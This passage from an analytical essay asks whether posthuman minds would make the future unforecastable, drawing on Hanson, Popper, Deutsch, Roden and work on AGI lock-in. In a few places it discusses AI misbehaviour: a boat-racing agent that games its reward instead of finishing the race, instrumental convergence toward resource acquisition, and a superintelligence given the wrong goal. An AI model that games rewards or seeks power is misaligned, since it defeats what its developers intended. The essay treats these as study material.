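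### Competition and economics

Selection arguments don't require us to know what most minds want. Suppose one mind in a thousand copies itself every year, its copies do the same, and the other minds never do. After ten years, the copiers will make up about half of the population. If resources are limited, the minds that are best at using them to copy themselves will tend to crowd out the rest, whatever their makers intended.

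Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies this reasoning to space. The colonists at the frontier, whether people or machines, will mostly descend from those who put the most effort into moving on quickly, because the others will have stayed behind. So we can guess something about their habits without knowing anything about the culture they came from.

Hanson made much more detailed predictions in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposed that the first posthuman minds would be "ems", which are working copies of particular human brains running on computers, and that nobody would yet have a much better kind of AI. His argument about wages goes like this:

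1. Once somebody has scanned a good worker, making another copy costs little more than the computer to run it on.
2. Employers will pay for more copies as long as a copy's work is worth more than its running costs.
3. Each extra copy adds to the supply of labour, which pushes wages down.
4. This continues until an em's wage only just covers the cost of running it.

Humans couldn't compete for most jobs at such wages, so Hanson expected them to live off their investments. He thought that most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and that the economy might double every month or so. The era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though two years would feel like two thousand to an em running a thousand times faster than a human.

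The prediction about wages is the best supported of these, because it needs only cheap copying, open competition, and enough ems willing to take the work. The more detailed story is much less likely to be right as a whole. If it contained ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 11%. The exercise is still useful because Hanson's readers can see which assumption each prediction depends on, which they couldn't do with Vinge's opaque wall.

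Yudkowsky objected to this sort of reasoning in the 1998 debate, arguing that a superintelligence could override what evolution favoured. On game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one agent. The objection is serious because if one mind could stop all the others from copying themselves, selection would end and that mind would set wages.

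Competition might also continue without anything like workers or firms. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator in 1998, expected large, stable organisations to dissolve into "teleological threads", chains of temporary systems that create one another for a series of purposes. Bostrom similarly writes that software minds which swap memories and skills might form a "functional soup" rather than a society of distinct persons. Economists could still discuss scarcity under those conditions, but they couldn't say what a typical worker earns, because there would be no distinct workers.

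Even if there are still separate agents, they may deal with each other in new ways. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping a promise one of its final goals and let its partner inspect its mind to confirm this. People can't do that, which is largely why they have courts, deposits and credit ratings. An economist could be right that posthuman minds would trade, but quite wrong about their society if he or she assumed they would need the same institutions.

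Selection also conflicts with the track hypothesis. Suppose a firm's founders build kindness into their ems, and the ems therefore refuse to make copies of themselves who would live at subsistence. The track hypothesis implies that the founders' values will shape the future, but selection implies that less scrupulous firms will outgrow theirs. To choose between these forecasts, we would have to know whether anyone could restrain the competition.

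### Physics and computation

The laws of physics would apply to posthuman minds regardless of their wishes or their number. Nielsen gave the speed of light as one example in 1998. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. There is no evidence that this is possible and good reason to think it isn't.

Even at the speed of light, a signal takes 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth's surface. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do, like Vinge's imaginary prisoner, that would feel like 18 hours. A reply from Mars, even when Mars is closest, would seem to take more than eleven years. Such minds would have to live close together, slow down, or accept long waits for replies. Hanson used the same reasoning to predict that ems would crowd into a few dense cities.

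Nielsen also mentioned the proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. If a mind depended on the exact quantum state of its brain, nobody could copy it perfectly. Hanson's argument about wages would then fail at its first step, unless an imperfect copy could do the job just as well.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could possibly run in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). A system with energy E can perform at most

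2E / (πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, E would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

If such a computer started at 10¹⁵ operations a second and its successors doubled in speed every two years, they would reach Lloyd's limit in a little under 240 years. If they doubled every month, as Hanson's em economy might, they would reach it in about ten years. So the equations in which knowledge or intelligence becomes infinite must fail eventually, at least if thinking requires computation. But the limit is so far above any present machine that we can learn almost nothing from it about the first few years.

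The speed of light would also limit growth in space. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to send out self-copying probes, because it would need only one successful launch. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra resources to defend the planet and work out how best to run it. Its territory would grow as a rough sphere at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach.

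The volume of a sphere whose radius grows at a constant speed is proportional to t³, where t is the time since launch, so its growth rate is 3/t. That is 0.3% a year after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Growth in resources would be bumpier, as Bostrom notes, because stars and galaxies are clumped together. No civilisation could keep doubling its supply of matter every month, or even every century. It could grow for a while by making better use of what it had, but Lloyd's result limits how much computing it could get from each kilogram.

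Physics only limits how large the sphere could be. Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would fill it also depends on instrumental convergence. He thinks a very wide range of goals would lead to expansion, but he admits that rivals might already have claimed the resources, and that uncertainty about unseen rivals complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. A mind might also want to leave the stars alone.

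A posthuman mind might discover that our physics is wrong. Physicists have made such mistakes before. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably not shone on the Earth for as long as 100 million years. The real figure is about 4.6 billion, because the Sun is powered by nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about. Kelvin's limit depended on his having thought of every important source of energy. The limit on signals is much more likely to hold, because it applies to any signal, whatever the technology.

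Limits on computation might constrain posthuman minds less than they seem to. Succinct Circuit Value, Nielsen's example of a practically unsolvable problem, is hard if you want a method that always gives the exact answer. A posthuman mind might never need such a method. It could often get by with good enough answers, just as a delivery company can use a good route for its vans without finding the shortest one.

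### How fast could the rest of the world follow?

In the 1998 debate, More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford similarly argued that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly and there is always some friction.

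More allowed that change would be faster if there were many superintelligences or if they far outperformed humans. He also made an exception for the case where advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrive before superintelligence. A mind that could already make whatever it needed would depend much less on anyone's cooperation.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a modern version of More's argument. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years.

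They don't treat such delays as permanent. They argue that once we know trials are the bottleneck, we should ask whether computer models could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. This is sensible advice, but it makes long-range forecasting harder, because anyone who predicts a ten-year delay is also predicting that nobody will find a way to shorten it.

Kapoor and colleagues write about a world that humans still run. If posthuman minds ran it, some delays would last longer than others. A clinical trial takes years partly because regulators demand it and partly because side effects can take years to appear. Posthuman minds could change the rules quickly, but they would still have to wait for side effects unless they could simulate a human body accurately.

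We also can't assume that past delays will repeat. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that where safety is critical, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. But some technologies spread fast. Sandberg recalled in 1998 that in the 1980s, when almost nobody but the rich owned a mobile phone, Swedes called it "yuppie-nalle", the yuppie's teddy bear. By 1998, phones were so common that owning one was no longer a status symbol.

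Other writers reject the idea that AI will replace human institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it "a scandal" that Vinge's picture still shapes the debate, and deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, we can keep forecasting with much of what we know about organisations, because posthuman minds won't have taken over. But that wouldn't help us predict what would happen if such minds did take over.

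### From outer limits to daily life

Here is a rough ranking of these predictions, with the most secure first:

| Prediction | How confident we can be | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No signal travels faster than light, and computing speed has a limit | Very | A basic error in present physics |
| Growth in the supply of matter eventually slows to a crawl | Very | The same |
| A capable mind with long-term aims values survival, information and resources to some degree | Fairly | Unusual goals, or training that makes it averse to power |
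| Many physical and social changes take years | Fairly, for the first few years | Fast robotic manufacturing, or minds that can bypass human institutions |
| Wages fall to the cost of running a copy | Fairly, if copying is cheap and competition is open | Limits on copying, merged minds, or a single ruler |
| The world fills with what the makers valued | Not very | Failed design, rivals, or disagreement among the makers |
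| Humans live comfortably off their investments | Hardly at all | Any of the above, or minds that ignore human property |

The first three predictions in the table fit two very different worlds equally well, even a thousand years after the first posthuman mind. In one, ten billion people live long and pleasant lives under the protection of a superintelligence. In the other, there are no people, and a superintelligence is calculating the digits of pi. Nothing travels faster than light in either world. In both, the superintelligence has kept itself running and sent probes to nearby stars, perhaps to protect the people in the first and to build more computers in the second.

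We can be most confident about what would be true whatever the minds wanted, but how people would live depends mostly on what the minds wanted. To forecast which of the two worlds we would get, we would need to know whether the makers succeeded in giving the superintelligence the values they intended, which is one of the hardest things to predict.

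## Was the human future ever predictable?

Nobody yet knows whether the makers of a superintelligence will give it the values they intend, but people have always lived with similar uncertainty. In 1985, for example, nobody could say how people would use the internet. Several philosophers have argued that the course of history was never predictable. If they are right, a posthuman mind might add little to our existing ignorance of the future.

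### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was "historicism", by which he meant theories, such as Marxism, that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to prophesy the next stage. He thought his earlier arguments had shown only that this was a poor method, but he now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces his outline, which goes like this:

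1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base such predictions.
5. So the historicists' basic aim is misconceived.

The first step is hard to deny, since nobody could explain the twentieth century without mentioning antibiotics or the atomic bomb. The argument depends mostly on the second. Popper's short argument for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose a machine is working on a long calculation and can't finish before noon tomorrow. If it could work out today what it will print, it would have finished today. Popper believed he could prove that no scientific predictor, human or machine,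 can predict its own future results, and he published his proof in *The Open Universe* (1982).

Popper didn't think this ruled out all predictions about society. An economist can still predict what will happen to the price of bread if the harvest fails. He claimed only that we can't predict historical developments to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. This claim is much more modest and easier to defend than his announcement.

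### Wheels and molehills

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre added four sources of unpredictability to the list of obstacles. He wanted to show that managers and social scientists lack the law-like knowledge of society that their authority depends on. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises the four sources.

Radically new ideas are one obstacle to predicting the human future. Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within the next ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is, and he explains the rim, the spokes and the axle. He then realises that nobody will invent the wheel later, because he has just invented it by describing it.

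MacIntyre's second source of unpredictability is that people who haven't made up their minds can't predict what they will decide. An observer might be able to, but she also has decisions to make, and these may affect the people she is observing. The third is that social life resembles a game in which rivals hide their plans and try to guess each other's guesses. The last is accident. William III of England died in 1702 after his horse stumbled, supposedly on a molehill, which no theory of monarchy could have predicted.

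MacIntyre thought a good deal remains predictable. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of his book, lists what people schedule, statistical regularities, and regularities in nature and social conditions as predictable. For example, you can predict that a shop will open at nine without knowing anything about the shopkeeper's inner life.

MacIntyre had made an earlier version of his case in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972). In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), the philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of it but thought it didn't need to appeal to unpredictability. He traced the unpredictability of many human events to self-interpretation, because how people understand what they are doing is part of what they are doing. A crowd walking through a capital city may be a procession, a protest or the start of a revolution, depending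 partly on what the marchers take it to be. Predicting such an event might require knowing what ideas people will have by then.

Nicholas Rescher argues that we can't predict even the questions future scientists will ask. According to First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*, which discusses his book *Unknowability*, he reasons that each answer raises new questions, and that we can't ask a question without the concepts it uses. The ancient Romans had no concept of an electronic computer, so they couldn't predict how computers would affect the twenty-first-century economy.

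This is true, but a forecaster can choose questions she understands. A Roman could have estimated how likely it was that Rome would have an emperor in two thousand years, or that more people would live in cities than on farms. He could have asked the second question, though he would have had trouble answering it because the answer depended on tractors and fertiliser factories. So Rescher's argument shows that there are limits to what we can ask about the posthuman world and that our answers will be worse, but not that every answer would be worthless.

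### Deutsch on prophecy

Deutsch, a follower of Popper who calls humans universal explainers, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. Prediction is drawing conclusions from a good explanation, while prophecy is claiming to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has yet.

*Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, gives the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. Even if the forecaster had somehow known that nuclear power was coming, he might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil by mid-century and that carbon dioxide wouldn't build up in the air. That would also have been wrong, because he couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

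Deutsch's example suggests that correctly guessing the big invention may not help forecasters much. They often hope the rest will follow from it, but people will also have new moral and political ideas about the invention.

Forecasts can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. *The Beginning of Infinity* (Berry, 2011), a review of Deutsch's book of the same name, retells Deutsch's story of a friend who worried in the 1970s about colour television. The screens needed europium, a rare element, to produce red, and the friend expected society to split into those who could afford a set and those who couldn't. He hadn't imagined that engineers would find other ways to make a colour screen.

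Deutsch goes further than Popper's argument requires. In a passage that the blogger Zender quotes, he writes that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Zender adds that people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power at all, so they didn't even consider it unlikely.

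A forecaster in 1900 didn't need to think of nuclear power to allow for it. She could have given some probability to "most electricity in France will come from a source we don't know about". If she had looked at how often people had found new sources of power in the nineteenth century, that probability needn't have been tiny.

Deutsch himself relies on something like probability. He told Walker that future people might know how to move Mars, and that nobody can know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. He still thinks we can predict Mars's orbit, because it would take extreme changes in the human condition for anyone to interfere with it. This sounds very much like saying interference is improbable. When Walker asked about a passage in the book that seemed to promise immortality within a few lifetimes, Deutsch said that if he had put it that way, it was a prophecy and he shouldn't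 have.

He also praised a book that predicted the Soviet Union wouldn't survive until 1984. It lasted until 1991, so the book was wrong about the date by a few years, but it was right about the collapse, which was very important. New ideas could have saved the Soviet system, but none did. If an explanation can support a forecast like that, prediction and prophecy are not sharply distinct.

### How much does the argument rule out?

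The obvious reply to Popper is that you can forecast an advance, and perhaps when it will arrive, without knowing its content. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, made a more precise forecast in 1965. He predicted that by 1975 a single chip could hold about 65,000 components, roughly a thousand times as many as at the time. He wasn't far off, although he couldn't have known every technique engineers would use to get there.

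MacIntyre's wheel is a misleading example here because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. A cure for cancer is easy to describe, and someone can predict one by 2050 without knowing how to make it.

However, this reply helps more with forecasting the arrival of a posthuman mind than with forecasting what comes after. People can try to forecast when somebody will build a superintelligence without knowing how it will work, as they did with television. But to forecast its effects on society, they may need details of its design that they don't have.

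Mises Wire also attacks the second step of Popper's argument. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later and that we don't have now, then we lack it now by definition, but this doesn't establish that there will be any such knowledge, or how much. Similarly, a professor might tell his class that they will fail to answer some exam questions because nobody can know answers they don't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam will contain any questions the class can't answer.

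This seems correct, and it means Popper's argument depends less on logic and more on history than he thought. We have excellent evidence that people will go on discovering things that matter, but that evidence comes from the past, and the conclusion is itself a forecast about the course of history. The philosopher Richard McDonough similarly thinks that Popper refutes only "scientific" forms of historicism. Any discovery that might prevent a revolution is a problem for somebody who says the revolution is inevitable, but somebody who gives it a 30% chance has already allowed for surprises.

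Popper's proof also covers posthuman minds. If no predictor can predict its own future results, a superintelligence can't foresee its own discoveries any better than we can foresee ours. It couldn't fully predict its own future, even if it could predict everything about our century. So the argument can't show that posthuman minds are unpredictable in a way that humans aren't.

Popper's proof applies when people forecast human history, because they are part of what they are forecasting, but not when they forecast what a posthuman mind will discover, because they are outsiders. An outsider with more computing power than that mind might succeed, but we would have less.

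Deutsch told Walker that people in a society where knowledge hardly grows can predict that their great-great-grandchildren will suffer from the same diseases as they do, unless something destroys the society first. When knowledge grows quickly, he said, the future is "opaque" even if the society survives. This makes predictability depend on the speed of discovery, which helps in judging how much unpredictability posthuman minds would add.

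Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of a discovery that would make some forecast worthless. The chance that the forecast survives fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If posthuman minds made discoveries ten times as fast as we do, fifty years would bring as many discoveries as five hundred years do now, and the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a difference of degree could be large enough to ruin most forecasts, if Vinge was right about the speed. Some forecasts, such as those based on the speed of light, are much safer.

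### The Wide Human

Roden thinks posthumans would also be unpredictable because of how they would come about. To explain why, he needs to say what makes something posthuman. He doesn't want to say that posthumans lack a human essence, because he thinks nobody has found one and essences play no role in science.

Roden starts from a very large system that he calls the Wide Human. It consists of biological humans together with the languages, laws, cities, machines and domestic animals that they depend on and that depend on them. Anything that cannot keep functioning without this system and helps to maintain it is "widely human", including both people and toothbrushes. Members of the species *Homo sapiens* are also "narrowly human".

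The disconnection thesis says that a descendant of the Wide Human is posthuman if and only if

- it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- it descends from something that has.

"Descendant" covers anything that a part of the system produces by technical means, and anything those products produce in turn. Roden compares disconnection to an animal going feral, in that the new thing can keep itself running and make more of its kind without us. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) counts only agents, since otherwise every abandoned ship and discarded phone would be posthuman.

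Under this definition, a superintelligence that needed people to run its power stations would still be widely human, however far its thoughts were beyond ours. A fairly stupid robot that could mine its own metal and build copies of itself would be posthuman. Roden thinks such a robot is unlikely but doesn't rule it out. By his standard, the AI systems of 2013 were clearly still widely human, because humans had to build, maintain and power them. Disconnection is therefore different from being much smarter than humans or thinking in an alien way, although either might bring it about.

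### Can anyone predict a disconnection?

Under the heading "Are Disconnections Predictable?", Roden argues roughly as follows:

1. Many technologies might produce a disconnection, and they may have little in common, so imagining one of them tells us nothing substantial about posthuman lives.
2. If a technology doesn't break the laws of physics, the only sure way to show that it is feasible is to make a working prototype.
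3. So until the technology is well developed, we have no reliable grounds for thinking that it could produce a disconnection.
4. Once there is a prototype, a disconnection may already be about to begin.
5. It is therefore plausible that any disconnection will be "diachronically emergent".
6. So nobody can predict its morally important features before it happens.

Roden takes the idea of diachronic emergence from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if a process produces it over time and nobody can infer it from the initial state without letting the process run.

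This kind of emergence happens only once, because after people have seen a process produce a result, they can predict that the same causes will produce it again. So if one disconnection occurred, observers could use it to forecast later ones of the same type. Roden also thinks people might one day study posthumans, perhaps with the help of go-betweens who can think in both human and posthuman ways.

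The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. The steps about prototypes concern whether a technology will work, while emergence concerns whether anyone could infer what would happen if it did. People can sometimes infer a technology's consequences without knowing whether it will work. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic bomb test, a committee of scientists led by James Franck warned the American government that using the bomb could set off a nuclear arms race. The committee predicted one of the technology's most morally important consequences without having a prototype that it knew would work.

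Roden could answer that physicists had a good theory of fission, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of posthuman minds. This is a fair answer, but it makes emergence depend on our current theories, which may change. He gives no argument that no one will find such a theory in time.

Some aspects of an emergent process can still be predictable. The work on cellular automata showed that you can sometimes predict a system's large-scale behaviour without running it, even when you can discover its details only by running it. Roden's argument works only if the morally important features are among the unpredictable details. Whether posthumans suffer may be one of those details, but whether they compete with us for energy looks more like large-scale behaviour.

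The disconnection thesis does not describe what posthumans would be like, because Roden defined them by their independence and left everything else open. That does not by itself make them impossible to forecast. The word "emigrant" does not specify where a person has gone, yet immigration officials can still make decent forecasts of where emigrants will go.

In this paper Roden mostly assumes emergence, though he presents it only as plausible. Ordinary experience with AI supports him better than his argument about prototypes does. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and assumed that this would teach it to finish the race. Instead it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly. If engineers make posthuman minds in a similar way, they too may find out what those minds are like only after making them.

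Published critics of Roden have mostly challenged other parts of his view. A review of his *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that we can't foresee what a technology will do and will probably notice the dangerous ones too late. It highlights his claim that technology augments itself, because a technique from one field often speeds up work in very different ones, so no one person or group controls its direction. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it applies to all modern technology.

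Roden's own historical example also involves an unforeseeable change that arose within the Wide Human, without any disconnection. Gottlob Frege and George Boole worked on formal logic in the nineteenth century, and programming languages later grew out of such work. No forecaster of their time could have guessed that formal logic would change the world economy.

*The King of Weird Futures*, another review of the book, develops this point. The reviewer expects the most disruptive changes to come from inside the Wide Human, rather than from minds that become strange after disconnecting, as animals on an island may quickly come to differ from their mainland relatives. Modern technology develops quickly and all over the world at once, and the Wide Human has far more resources than any breakaway group. If so, forecasting doesn't become hard at the moment of disconnection. It might already have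 been hard for decades, or it might not become much harder if the breakaway minds were few and dull.

Roden later wrote, in 2018, that the disconnection thesis has no criteria for determining when a disconnection occurs, and that the Wide Human may be "just another reification" of ourselves. The lack of criteria follows from his unbounded posthumanism, since if we can't say in general what an agent is, we can't say when one has disconnected. So "Will there be a disconnection by 2100?" is not yet a proper forecasting question, because nobody would know how to settle it.

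### Degree or kind

MacIntyre's four sources make a convenient checklist for what a new kind of mind would add:

| Source of unpredictability | An ordinary case | What posthuman minds might add |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas | The wheel | Many more of them per decade |
| Choices nobody has made yet | An undecided voter | Minds that can rewrite what they want |
| Rivals with hidden plans | Two generals before a battle | Rivals who can out-think us |
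| Accidents | William III's molehill | Nothing obvious |

Most of the changes imagined for posthuman minds extend what we already have. The best candidate for something new is a mind that can rewrite itself. Roden imagines an extreme version, a "hyperplastic" agent, which can change its own structure in as fine detail as it likes and still be able to make more changes. He assumes that an agent's beliefs and desires depend on its physical state but that nobody can infer them from it. If he is right, a hyperplastic agent couldn't tell what it would believe or want after its next change, so it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire. We constantly use those ideas to predict each other, but they wouldn't help us predict a hyperplastic agent.

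That would be a difference in kind, but Roden admits that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in worlds like ours. His assumption is also stronger than he suggests. People can't deduce their moods from chemistry, but they still learn from experience how coffee and wine affect them. An agent that often altered itself could learn the same way if it kept records and its changes weren't all completely new.

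A more ordinary difference seems more important. Past discoveries changed what people could do but left people themselves much as they were. A forecaster in 1800 knew nothing of telephones or anaesthetics, but could safely assume that people in 1900 would sleep every night, spend years raising each child, and almost all die before turning 100. The features of society that MacIntyre thought predictable, such as timetables and birth and death statistics, depend on facts like these. Roden makes a related point when he says that our political concerns presuppose "human invariants such as biological embodiment".

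If posthuman minds ran the world, forecasters could no longer rely on those facts, except about any remaining humans. This is a difference in kind, because it removes a premise that forecasters of human society have always used, which faster ordinary discovery alone would not do. It doesn't support the strong unforecastability claim, since the regularities of nature would remain, and we could still draw some inferences from competition or the usefulness of resources.

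Whether the human future can be forecast doesn't depend on disconnection. A colony of self-sufficient machines around another star would be posthuman by Roden's definition, but people on Earth might go on sleeping, raising children and keeping to their timetables as before. A superintelligence that took charge of every government but still needed human engineers would be widely human, and a forecaster who assumed that it would tire or age would be wrong.

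## Could posthuman minds make the future easier to predict?

Posthuman minds would remove some of the facts about human life that forecasters rely on, but they might also remove the deaths of rulers, which have upset many political forecasts. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, needed an heir because he was ageing. In 1969 he named Prince Juan Carlos and assured the country that everything was "tied up, and well tied up". Franco died in 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution, which the new king supported.

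Some writers think posthuman minds could make the future more predictable, either by holding society in one fixed arrangement or by forecasting much better than we do.

### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom suspects that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because better surveillance and communication would make one easier to run.

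A singleton would have no rival working against it, so forecasters would not face the problem of the heater and the air conditioner. If they also knew its goal, they could use the track hypothesis to predict roughly where the world was heading. But a singleton could still change its mind. An elected world government, for example, might reverse its policies every few years. And a world government that only prevented wars would leave religion and the economy about as hard to forecast as they are now.

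### Values that don't wear out

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work people can, could keep a singleton's values from changing. They claim that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to run institutions that would pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that anyone will choose to do it.

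The philosopher William MacAskill restates the mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that a single dominant power wants to keep some constitution forever. It could do the following:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Let that AGI run the country, or make every police and army robot obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
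4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the reloading to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

The copying is the easy part. Suppose that each stored copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A machine compares seven copies every year and resets any that disagree with the majority. The system then loses the bit only if at least four of the seven copies flip in the same year, and the chance of that is about

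35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³

If the AGI takes up a trillion bits, the chance of losing even one bit in a million years is about one in 29,000. No human tradition is preserved nearly as reliably. But the calculation assumes that the seven copies fail independently, and a war or a bad software update might damage them all at once.

The claim about millions of years needs much stronger assumptions than the claim about storage. Engineers must be able to reliably give an AGI the goal they intend. Whoever holds most of the world's economic and military power must set up the institution and let it defend itself. There must also be no outside force, such as an alien civilisation, strong enough to overthrow it. To have even a 50% chance of lasting a million years, the institution must keep its annual risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million. An annual risk of one in a thousand would be impressive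 for a government, but it would give the institution only a 50% chance of lasting about 700 years.

MacAskill thinks history has been so changeable partly because rulers die, can't choose the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Franco had all three problems. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A future dictator might design a population that sincerely approved of the regime, and so would not need a secret police. Individuals could also make their own views permanent, for example by making their faith immune to evidence.

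MacAskill also expects fewer surprises from technology in the long run. A society might reach "technological maturity", the point where it has discovered essentially everything it could. Popper's argument against predicting history depends on the growth of knowledge, so it would be much weaker for such a society.

### How a fixed order could fail

Engineers might get the AGI's goal wrong. The resulting order could still be very stable, but it wouldn't be the one its founders had planned or anybody had forecast.

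The meaning of a constitution can also drift even if the stored text and the stored AGI stay the same. Suppose the constitution gives each person one vote, and minds then begin to copy and merge themselves, as Vinge expected. The reloaded original has never encountered such a case, just as James Madison never encountered phone tapping. It can only rule sensibly if somebody teaches it about merged minds, and its ruling may depend on what they teach it.

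Rivals could also disrupt lock-in. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that one power will dominate the world in the decades after AGI, but he doesn't think lock-in requires this. Each country could fix its own order, and countries could sign treaties for AGIs to enforce, after checking that one another's systems would comply. If defence became much easier than attack, no country could interfere with the others. Lock-in across several countries seems possible, but a country that never changes may fall behind one that does. The treaties would therefore have to restrain growth and weapons research on every side, at least until there was nothing important left to discover.

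An order that lasted long enough might also encounter aliens. MacAskill guesses that if intelligent life disappeared from Earth for good, there would be about a 50% chance of aliens eventually settling our part of the cosmos. If he is right, an Earth-based order that lasts for billions of years has a fair chance of meeting them, and its founders can't know what they will be like.

These objections don't rule out lock-in, but they make "trillions of years" look like an upper limit rather than an estimate. Even a few stable centuries would greatly help forecasters.

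### Betting before the wheel stops

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball settled in one slot. Knowing that the ball will stay where it lands doesn't help someone who has to bet before the spin.

Suppose that ten constitutions are equally likely to win, and that the winner will last a million years. A forecaster today can give each constitution only a 10% chance of being in force a thousand years after the contest. She can give it the same chance 900,000 years after the contest, so the later date is no harder to forecast. The day after the contest, anyone who knows the result can say with near certainty which constitution will be in force at both dates.

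Finnveden and his colleagues call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if people are notably uncertain before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in therefore makes the future more predictable by definition, but whether posthuman minds would cause it is still an open question.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. A forecaster's typical error depends on the square root of the variance, and the square root of two-thirds is about 0.82. A well-informed forecaster in 2100 would therefore typically make errors about 18% smaller than today's when judging how good the future will be. That is useful, but much less dramatic than the title of his summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could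 soon get set in stone*. The estimate is also a personal judgement, and it concerns how good the future will be rather than what will happen in it.

### Machines that forecast

Nobody can test a posthuman forecaster yet, but existing AI systems are quickly catching up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's next update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

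That happened sooner, in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The leading system came from a firm called Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and so depend less on looking up data. Three months earlier, the superforecasters had led on those questions by 0.039 to 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

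Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *Not So Fast* that the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024. The benchmark therefore compared new machines with an old human score, using a statistical adjustment to account for the gap. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time.

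The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to a team of its ten best AI forecasting programs, or "bots", and a team of human professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b / h)

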